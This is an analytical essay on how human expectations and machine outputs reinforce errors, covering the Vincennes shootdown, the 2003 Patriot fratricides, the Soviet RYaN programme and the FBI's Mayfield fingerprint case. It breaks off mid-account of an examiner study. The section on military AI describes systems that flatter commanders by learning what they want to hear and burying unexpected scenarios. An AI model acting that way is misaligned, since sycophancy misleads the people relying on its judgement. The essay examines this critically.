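Shortly after 10:23:45 the coordinator began reporting on the captain's voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this whenever there was a gap on the circuit, and by the end he was shouting. The air-defence adviser passed the reports on to Rogers without checking them. Crist pointed out that a glance at the read-out on the adviser's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser testified. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

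Three other crew members supported the coordinator. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his own endorsement that it was unclear whether they had reached the conclusion independently. If they had not, Rogers may have heard one mistake from four people. Crowe thought it unlikely that the coordinator's report alone would have settled the decision, while Crist thought it might have been pivotal.

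Fogarty could not reconcile the reports with the tapes, so he sent for a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he suggested scenario fulfilment as the explanation. The coordinator already expected an attack, and the Mode II report convinced him that the aircraft was an F-14. According to the Fogarty report, he then distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". This goes further than ordinary confirmation bias, in which a person may ignore a rising altitude or explain it away. On this theory, the coordinator reported a falling altitude while his console showed a rising one.

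This explanation is hard to test, because the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and inferred the coordinator's state of mind from his mistake. Fogarty also suggested more simply that the coordinator may have confused altitude with range on his read-out, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. If someone hears ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles as thousands of feet, the aircraft seems to be losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate of descent that Crist attributed to the reports. But the coordinator remembered seeing a decline, and both explanations could be true, since a man who expects a dive is less likely to notice that he has read the wrong number.

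The crew's memories are a further problem. Several crew members recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and some of them placed it before the missiles hit. The airliner did pass through that height, but about 33 seconds after the first hit, as it fell towards the sea.

### Track number 4474

Rogers came to believe that the descent was real but belonged to another aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives Rogers's account, based on interviews with him. The Vincennes's computer first gave the airliner the track number 4474. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was also tracking the airliner and reported it over the ships' shared data network as 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474, without alerting anyone. By coincidence, another ship then gave 4474 to an American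 A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?", somebody typed in the number instead of selecting the aircraft on the screen. The answer was that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The tapes record much of this, showing track number 4474 changing to 4131 at 10:18 and 4474 reappearing at 10:21 on a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. At 10:22 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. Fogarty still ruled out a confusion of tracks on the network because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 at the time, but this does not answer Rogers's account, which depends on 4474.

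Dotterway compared 18 altitudes that crew members remembered with the recorded ones. Six of the eight from before 10:23 were within 2,000 feet of the recorded altitude, but nine of the ten from 10:23 onwards were more than 2,000 feet too low. She concluded that the crew had been looking at two aircraft.

The altitudes are weaker evidence than they seem, because confusing altitude with range, or remembering the falling wreck, would also make the later figures too low. Also, the A-6's track disappeared from the Vincennes's system 40 seconds after the operator looked it up, so nobody could still have been reading it when the coordinator began reporting a descent to the captain. The speeds are better evidence, because two crew members recalled 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's 448, while the airliner was flying at about 385 when the ship fired its missiles.

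Cox treats the mix-up as established. It seems safer to say that someone probably read out the A-6's figures, and that this may have started the talk of a descent but cannot account for all of it. The Fogarty report contains no account from the operator who looked up 4474, and nobody recorded the internal voice circuit.

If Rogers was right, the answer he got from the system was accurate but described the wrong aircraft. The A-6's descent was new information that nobody's suspicion had produced, so this would not have been a closed loop of belief.

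### The same aircraft from the USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes. Its crew heard the Vincennes report over the radio that the aircraft was an F-14, but they also watched it on their own equipment. The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, had a missile radar pointed at the aircraft. A fighter would probably have reacted, but the aircraft did not, and it kept climbing. Two of the crew identified it as a "Haj flight", sailors' slang for the regular Iran Air service, and said they reported this to a senior officer, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

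Neither ship detected any radar signals from the aircraft. Carlson took this as a sign that it was harmless. Rogers held his fire at 20 nautical miles because of the lack of signals, but he also knew that an F-14 could attack with its radar off.

The Sides is a useful comparison because its crew received the same F-14 label and did not all accept it. The comparison can't show why the Vincennes went wrong, because too much else differed. The Sides was not fighting speedboats, and the aircraft was going to pass it rather than fly towards it. Carlson also may not have identified the aircraft correctly. Cox writes that he thought it was an airliner, but the Fogarty report gives his reasons as the aircraft's path, the lack of radar signals, past experience and the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships. The last reason suggests he thought it could still be an F-14.

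Carlson did not tell the Vincennes what he thought. He could not see its displays but, according to Cox, assumed that a ship with Aegis had a better picture than his own. Because he deferred to the system, the best independent evidence in the area never reached Rogers.

### Did Aegis work?

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Aegis recorded a climb and a Mode III code, which military aircraft also use. Kahn and colleagues go further than Fogarty and wrongly state that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this was a job for people.

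The first argument against the design is that the large screens could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, a crew member had to look down at a small read-out, remember a number and compare it with the next one, while the ship was turning so hard that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. The large screens could, however, show a typed label saying "F-14". The supervisor's listening area did not follow the aircraft as it moved, and the track number changed without an alert. The controls were also awkward. In the last two minutes, one operator pressed the same request button more than 20 times because a less experienced officer had not completed the steps needed to authorise the request.

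The official recommendations support this criticism. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the listening area follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the captain to have the vital data in one place. These changes addressed some of the features that had misled the crew, so the design contributed to the crew's error even though the sensors and software "functioned as designed".

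Even so, the displays did not make the error inevitable. In four radio warnings, the Vincennes crew gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. The people sending those warnings were correctly reporting a climb minutes before others in the same room reported a dive. The display design made the climb easy to miss, and people were less likely to look for it because they expected an attack.

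The Vincennes case fits one-way imposition best. The crew's belief led to the F-14 label on one display, but the machine did little to sustain that belief. Its altitude data contradicted the crew, and none of its automatic alerts went off. The strongest argument for two-way amplification is that the label strengthened the suspicion that had produced it, as Crist implied. Crowe doubted that the crew would have acted differently without the label, since the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy. The missing console records prevent a firm answer, so the evidence supports at most imposition with a single round of feedback.

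### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003 the error began with the machine. The Patriot is a US Army missile system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. At 2:48 in the morning on 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Such missiles home in on radars, so the battery's crew had reason to think they were the target.

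Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. One contributing factor was "wide classification criteria", in the words of the minister's statement as quoted in The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004). Broad criteria identify more real missiles but also misclassify more friendly aircraft as missiles. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably because it lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had seemed to the crew to be working normally. They had no sign that they were failing to identify themselves, and the battery had no friendly reply to contradict the computer's classification.

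The battery was also in what FlightGlobal calls "autonomous mode". The magazine links this to the battery's communications equipment, so the phrase appears to mean that the crew were working without the wider network, not that the computer was firing by itself. Either way, the crew had fewer chances to hear from someone with other evidence.

Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed the radar. Kahn and colleagues add that the Patriot had been mistaken for an enemy missile system. One false identification had led to another, because the aircrew were reacting to a radar that was treating them as a target.

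The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance and considered the system a substantial success overall. Fox News reported that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the 11 targets they hit were friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. Identification equipment had worked badly, and there was no good way to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel calling the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

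Training made it harder for crews to provide the missing check. Kahn and colleagues report criticism that it relied on "rote drills" instead of practice in judgement, and that operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged that trust. In 2002 guidance, the Army warned that crews facing a ballistic missile would have very little time to decide. In some of the 2003 incidents, the computer was not in its fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the target it proposed.

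This is one-way deference. Nothing suggests that the crew's suspicion changed how the computer classified the Tornado, and if the computer had classified it as a friendly aircraft, the crew would have had no reason to fire. The panel's complaint about excessive autonomy suggests that the F/A-18 belongs in the same group. There was some mutual reliance, because designers who require human confirmation assume that the human will check, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the computer. The crew that fired on the Tornado may also have formed no strong belief of their own. They were following self-defence rules, which may have left them little to decide once the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at them.

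### How the Navy and the Army divided the work

Aegis and Patriot offer their crews similar choices, which Kahn and colleagues compare mode by mode. With either system, the crew can identify every aircraft themselves, let the computer identify aircraft, let it pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire unless a person stops it. Aegis crews can also turn on some automatic functions separately, for example by having the computer query transponders in one area while sailors decide what each aircraft is.

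The Army made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, while the Navy gave more of the work to people. Several trained sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the computer is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human, and they conclude that neither protects against disaster. An organisation's policies do, however, influence which mistakes its crews are likely to make.

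Three shootdowns are too few to separate the effect of policy from the effects of other differences, particularly since the Patriot crews had to prepare for ballistic missiles and the Vincennes was in a gunfight. "A bias towards the human" is also a loose description of what happened on the Vincennes. The crew believed a Mode II code from one piece of equipment, which fitted an attack, and disregarded the altitude on another, so they did not distrust their machine in general.

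Doubting the equipment does not necessarily make a crew more careful about firing, either. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may not be working, and advises crews to get as many air units as possible onto the contact. But if time is short and the correct reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew applying that rule to the Tornado, whose transponder was not working, would have had to treat it as an enemy too.

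## The Soviet RYaN programme for predicting a nuclear attack

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had minutes at most to decide, but the Soviet Union spent ten years looking for signs that the United States was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. Haste can't explain what went wrong with that search. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, called it RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad looked for signs of preparation that headquarters had listed for them, while a computer model in Moscow scored Soviet strength against American strength.

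The fullest account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advised the White House. The panel read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but many of its sources are blacked out in the version released in 2015. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, adds excerpts from KGB instructions smuggled out by Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He is also a major source on the London station, so much of the story depends on his word.

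### What headquarters asked for

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the programme to his officers in the spring of 1981. The National Security Archive (2018) published a record of a secret talk on 25 March, while Fischer dates the announcement to May. The first lists reached KGB stations that November. Some officers thought the deadline had been too short for anyone to draw up sensible lists.

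Fischer traces the choice of signs to the German invasion of June 1941. Stalin had received accurate warnings and explained them away. He distrusted spies, whom an enemy could feed false information, and preferred indirect signs that an enemy could not hide. His chief of military intelligence suggested watching the price of mutton in occupied Europe. He reasoned that the Germans would need sheepskin coats for a Russian winter, and that slaughtering the sheep would flood the market with cheap meat. But Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not prepare for winter.

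RYaN's planners seem to have concluded from Stalin's trust in Hitler forty years earlier that they should assume the worst about Washington. The KGB asked its London station to monitor the prices paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid, and to visit meat-packing plants to check for mass slaughter of livestock. Officers also watched for lights on late at night in government offices. According to the Board, officers in the United States had to track movements of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings.

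In February 1983 headquarters declared the task urgent. It reasoned that even a secret decision to attack would require consultations and preparations that an outsider could observe, and it estimated that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary decision and the strike. It told stations that nuclear consultations within NATO were probably one stage of immediate preparation. Stations now had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had found anything.

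The urgency came from the Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in West Germany that year. The KGB calculated that it could hit distant targets in the Soviet Union within four to six minutes. The Board points out that Warsaw Pact sources gave the missile's range as 2,500 kilometres. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

### The computer's score

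The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s, before the lists existed, and began using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without one. The Advisory Board describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements, covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received monthly reports based on the model.

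The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 100 | The power of the United States, by definition |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

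KGB analysts had hoped that technological progress would raise the score, but it fell to within five points of the critical threshold of 40. Below that threshold, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board's report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the text before this claim, so outside readers cannot judge how good its source was. The Board found no evidence that anyone had tied the model to military plans.

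The score measured the Soviet Union's strength relative to the United States. Analysts read a low score as a sign of danger because they assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might be tempted to strike. But the Soviet economy would have fallen behind whether or not Washington was planning a war, so a low score was almost no evidence that an attack was coming (its likelihood ratio was close to one).

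The Board said it was "not clear" how much the number influenced the leaders, but suspected that it would appeal to them because almost all had trained as engineers. Fischer reports that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to produce a forecast that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, and the alert followed within months. That February, American aircraft and warships had also begun to probe Soviet borders in a secret campaign meant to unsettle Moscow. Either the forecast or the campaign could have prompted the alert.

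### Where the circle closed

The best evidence of a loop comes from the London station. None of the political officers working on RYaN there believed that an attack was close. The station kept sending alarming reports even after two of these officers told its head in 1983 that Moscow was mistaken, and that the station might be partly to blame because it had sent such reports to satisfy headquarters.

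In March 1984 the head of station ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The story came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB stations did not normally give specific sources in such cables, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell whether the information came from a newspaper or a spy. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters singled out that report as especially interesting.

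The Board describes this as "a self-reinforcing cycle". The leaders' fear determined what went on the lists, the lists determined what officers noticed, and their reports then seemed to justify the fear. Hospitals also need blood in peacetime, so a blood drive was almost as likely when no attack was coming as when one was.

An example with invented numbers shows how far selective reporting can mislead, even if every report is true. Suppose a list contains 20 signs. Each appears in 10 per cent of ordinary fortnights and in 15 per cent of fortnights before an attack, independently of the others. In a typical ordinary fortnight, two signs appear and 18 do not. A sign that appears has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, and one that does not appear has a ratio of 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. The full record therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by

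1.5² × (0.85/0.90)¹⁸ ≈ 0.80,

and headquarters should worry slightly less than before. If it hears only about the two signs that appeared, it will multiply the odds by 2.25 instead. After six such fortnights the odds will have risen about 130-fold, whereas the full record would have cut them by nearly three-quarters.

Stations had to report even when they had found nothing, and these reports could have supplied the negative findings missing from the record. But the London station often failed to send them, and its officers forwarded whatever "evidence" they could find.

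If Soviet leaders had held different beliefs, the reports would have been different, since nobody would have cabled Moscow about blood donors without the list. The computer's score would mostly have stayed the same. Soviet beliefs influenced the choice of factors and thresholds, but fear of an attack did not lower the figures for the labour force or the currency reserves. The Board says that even trivial items from public sources entered the database, but it does not establish that they changed the score. The part of RYaN that relied on officers and cables therefore fits a closed loop of belief best, while the computer gave the same fear additional support that looked more scientific.

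The test also requires that different reports would have changed the leaders' minds, which is harder to show. The reports certainly impressed KGB headquarters, but much less is known about their effect on the Politburo.

### What could have broken it

The officers' disbelief was useful evidence, because they lived among the people who were supposedly preparing for war, but their reports reached Moscow without their doubts. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service and put its agents to work on RYaN, also thought the programme was a waste of time, but according to Fischer he regarded the orders as not open to discussion.

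Spies with access to decisions in Washington or at NATO could have supplied independent evidence, but by the 1980s the KGB had trouble recruiting such people in Britain and the United States. This is one reason its officers were counting lit windows. Even a real document did not necessarily help. When headquarters obtained a NATO paper calling for better communications in a crisis, it told its London officers that this was another significant sign of preparations for a surprise attack. This was confirmation bias, because an alliance trying to avoid an accidental war would also want better communications.

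The loop also took in information from outside, some of which made matters worse. In April 1983 American naval aircraft carried out a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. The Board quotes an FBI warning that double agents under American control had passed on material that could be read as evidence of plans to strike first. Soviet leaders had real grounds for thinking the United States was hostile, but RYaN's reports were poor evidence that it was about to attack.

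By the autumn of 1984 the fear was fading. The Board thought the most important reason was probably that the attack Soviet leaders had expected for more than two years had not come. It also presumed that the huge collection effort had found no concrete signs of one. If so, the evidence did eventually matter, but the leadership also changed that year, and nobody can separate the effect of those changes from that of the evidence. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, died in February. The Politburo later dismissed Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff and the most outspoken pessimist in the armed forces, and the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, died in December.

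The programme continued after the belief behind it had faded. When the acting head of the London station raised RYaN with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, the colleague answered with a swear word. Fischer notes that Soviet intelligence did not cancel RYaN until November 1991, when stations were still sending their fortnightly reports.

### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. This time the script moved NATO's forces through each stage of alert, and the staff tested new procedures. The exercise imitated the consultations that the KGB's February instructions treated as a stage of immediate preparation for an attack, so anyone working from those instructions would have had reason to notice.

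According to Gordievsky, headquarters sent an urgent cable to its stations in western Europe on the night of 8 or 9 November. The cable wrongly reported that American forces there had gone on alert and gave several possible explanations, including a countdown to a nuclear attack. The Board adds that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness, that helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and that Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. By 11 November the alert seemed to be over.

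The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to get the Board's report released, presents the report as proof that the war scare was real. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls RYaN the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history and argues that such a network created conditions "ripe for a false alarm". The Board was more cautious. It had "little doubt" that the exercise worried the Soviets but found the depth of their concern hard to gauge, and acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

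*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) rejects the idea that the Able Archer exercise almost caused a war. Using East German, Czechoslovak and other archives, Miles concludes that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time and was still little more than a research project. He also shows that the story of a near miss rests mainly on four publications, which all go back to Gordievsky's memory and so should not be counted as independent sources. The KGB documents that Gordievsky published confirm that RYaN existed but do not connect it with Able Archer. Fischer had already noticed that the urgent cable was missing from these documents, and that senior Soviet officials told a researcher they had never heard of the exercise.

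Miles also quotes Andropov telling the head of the East German secret police in July 1981, a few months after announcing RYaN, that the United States "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a ...". This suggests that Andropov's own reports had not convinced him that a strike was imminent, although he may have changed his mind by 1983.

Miles's account of RYaN's role is more convincing than the Board's. He describes an unfinished project, while the Board describes a model that sent monthly reports to the Politburo, and the censored sources make the conflict difficult to resolve. But the Board's own dates tend to support Miles. The KGB assembled a section of 50 officers to process RYaN information only in the winter after the exercise, and the Greenham Common cable and the praise for the blood-donor report both date from March 1984. The best-documented examples of the feedback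 loop therefore came about four months too late to have increased the danger in November.

His case against the alert itself is weaker, because the evidence about Soviet aircraft does not depend on Gordievsky. Some Soviet commanders evidently took precautions, but they may have done so even without RYaN. Soviet planners had long assumed that NATO would use an exercise as cover for an attack, as Soviet forces had done before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

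An American response could have made the situation more dangerous. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised his superiors against raising American readiness to match it. If they had raised it, KGB officers checking the false report of an American alert would have found a real one. The Board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

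The Board criticised American analysts much more strongly, because in 1984 they dismissed Soviet fears as propaganda and explained away facts that did not fit. It wanted them to set out each serious interpretation and rate separately how likely it was to be true and how much harm would follow if they wrongly rejected it. By that reasoning, a war scare that was probably exaggerated could still justify precautions.

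### Could AI trained on doctrine repeat the pattern?

RYaN's programmers built their model around the factors that had mattered in the last great war. Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, an article in the journal of the United Service Institution of India, argues that armed forces are now doing something similar with AI. Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval commander, describes a "closed epistemic loop" with five stages:

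- Planners build assumptions into a system, such as the belief that an adversary will behave as it has before.
- Engineers train the system on historical data that reflect the same assumptions.
- The system can still generate unlikely scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores and they end up in an annex.
- Commanders under pressure accept the outputs that fit existing doctrine, because only a departure from it needs justifying, and each acceptance strengthens the original assumptions.
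- Ranking by confidence and by fit with the user's intentions then keeps the unexpected scenarios away from the people who decide.

Sycophancy makes the loop tighter, in Srivatsan's view, because the system learns what the commander would like to hear.

Srivatsan does not make the comparison with RYaN, and the two cases err in opposite directions. RYaN's planners assumed the worst and treated a blood drive as a sign of danger. The loop that Srivatsan fears would make commanders complacent, because a system trained on an enemy's past restraint would rate an end to that restraint as improbable. In both cases, an institution chooses data based on what it already believes, and those data later seem to confirm the belief.

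In *Losing the Loop*, a pair of essays for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) are more concerned with what happens after a decision. If commanders judge the results of a strike through the same data systems that recommended it, they may infer success instead of observing it. The decision loop then becomes "self-referential", and errors spread because nobody compares the system's picture with conditions on the ground. Annett and Giordano propose, but have not tested, compulsory human checkpoints, outputs that people can inspect and decision logs that they can audit.

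Nobody has yet supported these hypotheses with measurements. Srivatsan writes that four incidents from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel "validate" the idea. In one, AI tools supposedly gave a low probability to Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz because earlier data pointed to proxy warfare. The article does not give the probability, the training data or the briefings that commanders saw, and planners without AI might have made the same mistake. Annett and Giordano refer to "measurable cognitive effects" but report no measurements.

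A fair test would need the system's scenario rankings from before the event and a record of what the commanders already believed and which scenarios they read. Researchers could then give the same intelligence to a system trained on different assumptions and see whether it ranked the scenario that came true any higher.

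## Fingerprint and face searches that led to the wrong person

The KGB's officers looked for the signs on a list and found them. In 2004 an FBI fingerprint examiner did something similar on a much smaller scale. While comparing a blurred print from a crime scene with the clear fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, he began to see features of the clear print in the blurred one. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody over a bombing in Spain that he had nothing to do with.

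The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) gives a detailed account. The office's investigators interviewed about 70 people and consulted three fingerprint examiners from outside the FBI. But the FBI laboratory had not required staff to record their reasons for an identification, so much of the account relies on what they remembered after learning they had been wrong.

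### How the FBI identified Mayfield

On 11 March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent photographs of the fingerprints on the bag to the FBI. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI laboratory, marked seven "points" on the print labelled LFP 17, places where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. A computer compared these with databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people and returned lists of up to 20 candidates. The computer only ranks candidates, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches.

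Mayfield's left index finger was fourth on one list. His prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager, on a charge that was later dismissed. Green decided the finger matched LFP 17 and, as was normal practice, did not compare LFP 17 with the rest of the list. His unit chief, Michael Wieners, looked at the two images and said the comparison looked good. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, formally verified the identification on 19 March, knowing a colleague had already made it. Two other examiners looked informally and noticed differences as well as similarities, but neither took the time to finish the comparison.

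The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. It found nothing that linked him to the bombing and no record of foreign travel, and his passport had expired. One agent remarked that if he was guilty he was "one cool customer". Instead of doubting the fingerprint, the investigators supposed that he had travelled under another name, or had touched the bag in America before somebody else took it to Spain.

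Agents also reported that Mayfield was turning into driveways and circling his house, apparently to find out whether anyone was following him. The US attorney in Oregon later said that the head of the FBI's Portland office wanted a warrant partly because Mayfield seemed to know he was being watched. In this part of the case, the FBI's suspicion caused the behaviour that then supported it, but no machine was involved.

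On 13 April the FBI learned that Spanish examiners had compared Mayfield's prints with LFP 17 and reported the result as "negativo". The FBI laboratory had not asked the examiners for their reasons when, two days later, it said it was "absolutely confident" in the identification. Wieners then went to Madrid to explain the identification. He later told a prosecutor that the Spanish laboratory neglected the finest details because it had less expertise.

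The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, after journalists began asking about an American suspect. On 19 May a court-appointed expert agreed that the print was his. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

### Features borrowed from the other print

Ten points in LFP 17 really were broadly consistent with both Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers, in position and in the number of ridges between points, which the Inspector General called extremely unusual. But Green eventually listed 15 points. The other five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and the outside examiners saw little or no sign of them in LFP 17 when they examined it alone. Green had seen them in Mayfield's clear print and then "found" them in the blurred one, which the review called circular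 reasoning.

The seven points that Green had marked for the computer record what he saw before he knew of Mayfield's print. Afterwards he changed five of them. He reinterpreted three splits as endings and one ending as a split, and he moved another ending down by one ridge. Every change made his reading of LFP 17 match Mayfield's print more closely. When Daoud's prints arrived, they showed that Green's first reading had been right on four of the five. He told investigators that he routinely ignored his earlier marks when he began a comparison, so he never had to ask why the two readings differed.

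The examiners treated the smallest details, such as pores and the edges of ridges, in the same way, counting matches as evidence and apparently attributing differences to distortion. Wieners found a pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", but the dots were missing from most of the FBI's copies of Mayfield's print, including another impression taken on the same day. None of the details they counted matched Daoud's finger.

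They also had to account for the whole upper left part of LFP 17, which matched nothing in Mayfield's print. Wieners said it gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed it to a separate touch, although the ridges continued smoothly across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides. Under the laboratory's rules, a single difference without a valid explanation should have ruled out the identification.

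If an examiner sees a feature in LFP 17 only because the suspect's print has it, the examiner is about as likely to "find" it whether or not the suspect left LFP 17. The feature's likelihood ratio is therefore close to one. Counting such features as further points of agreement is a form of correlation neglect, because they come from the suspect's print and are not independent observations of LFP 17.

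The computer contributed to the error mainly by putting an unusually similar print in front of Green, whose confirmation bias then led him to declare a match. His belief did not influence the search results, because the computer used points he had marked before he saw Mayfield's print. He was not simply deferring to the computer either, since it had ranked three other prints above Mayfield's, and he had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. Some of the international experts whom the FBI consulted blamed too much faith in the computer, but the Inspector General was not persuaded, for much the same reasons.

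The examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they made the identification, so prejudice against his religion does not explain the original error. By the time of the Spanish report, they knew both his religion and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the identification more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

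### Why a large database returns convincing look-alikes

A fingerprint search lists the stored prints that most resemble the one from the crime scene. If the person who left that print is in the database, their print should be on the list. Daoud was not in the database, so nobody on Green's list had left the print, but the computer had selected their prints from millions because they resembled it.

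Suppose that one person in 10 million (an invented figure) has a finger that resembles a crime-scene print closely enough to fool an examiner. Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance that the person who left the print is among those compared, that everyone compared is equally likely to have left it, and that the finger that left it always shows this resemblance.

| People compared | Expected number of innocent look-alikes | Chance that someone who resembles the print left it |
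|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single suspect) | 0.0000001 | over 99.9999% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 83% |
| 47 million | 4.7 | 9.6% |

In the last row, each person in the database starts with a chance of about one in 94 million of having left the print. The resemblance multiplies the odds by 10 million, which raises them to about 10 to 94, a probability of 9.6 per cent. Even if the true source is not in the database, the chance of finding at least one look-alike is 99 per cent.

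The resemblance has the same likelihood ratio in every row, but the rows differ in how much reason there was to suspect the person before anyone compared the prints. Detectives with one suspect usually have other evidence against that person, whereas a database search produces a name with no other evidence. An examiner who draws the same conclusion from the same resemblance in both situations will be far too confident in the database case.

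Nobody knew how rare a resemblance like Mayfield's was, and the Inspector General found no systematic study of the question. Examiners relied on experience instead. Kenneth Moses, the court-appointed expert, said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing eight points, and that many American laboratories were comfortable with eight. Such experience may be a poor guide to how often similar prints turn up in a search of 47 million people.

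Ken Smith, an examiner with the US Postal Inspection Service, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated certified examiners' mistakes. He told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications, and that all but one involved candidates from a computer search. Smith gave these figures from memory and did not say what share of all identifications began with a computer search, so they do not show how risky searches are compared with other methods. But they suggest that Mayfield's case was unusual mainly because of the publicity it received.

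### Does the computer's ranking influence examiners?

A ranked list also shows the examiner which candidate the computer ranked as most likely. To test whether this matters, Dror and Wertheim (2011) altered the automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) lists that 23 working examiners received. The study appeared as *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* and again as a shorter paper in 2012.

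The examiners did the comparisons as part of their normal casework and did not know about the experiment. Each received 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20. They had to judge every candidate, which came to 2,400 comparisons each and 55,200 in all. About half the lists contained the right print. The researchers placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, and varied its position between examiners who received the same crime-scene print.

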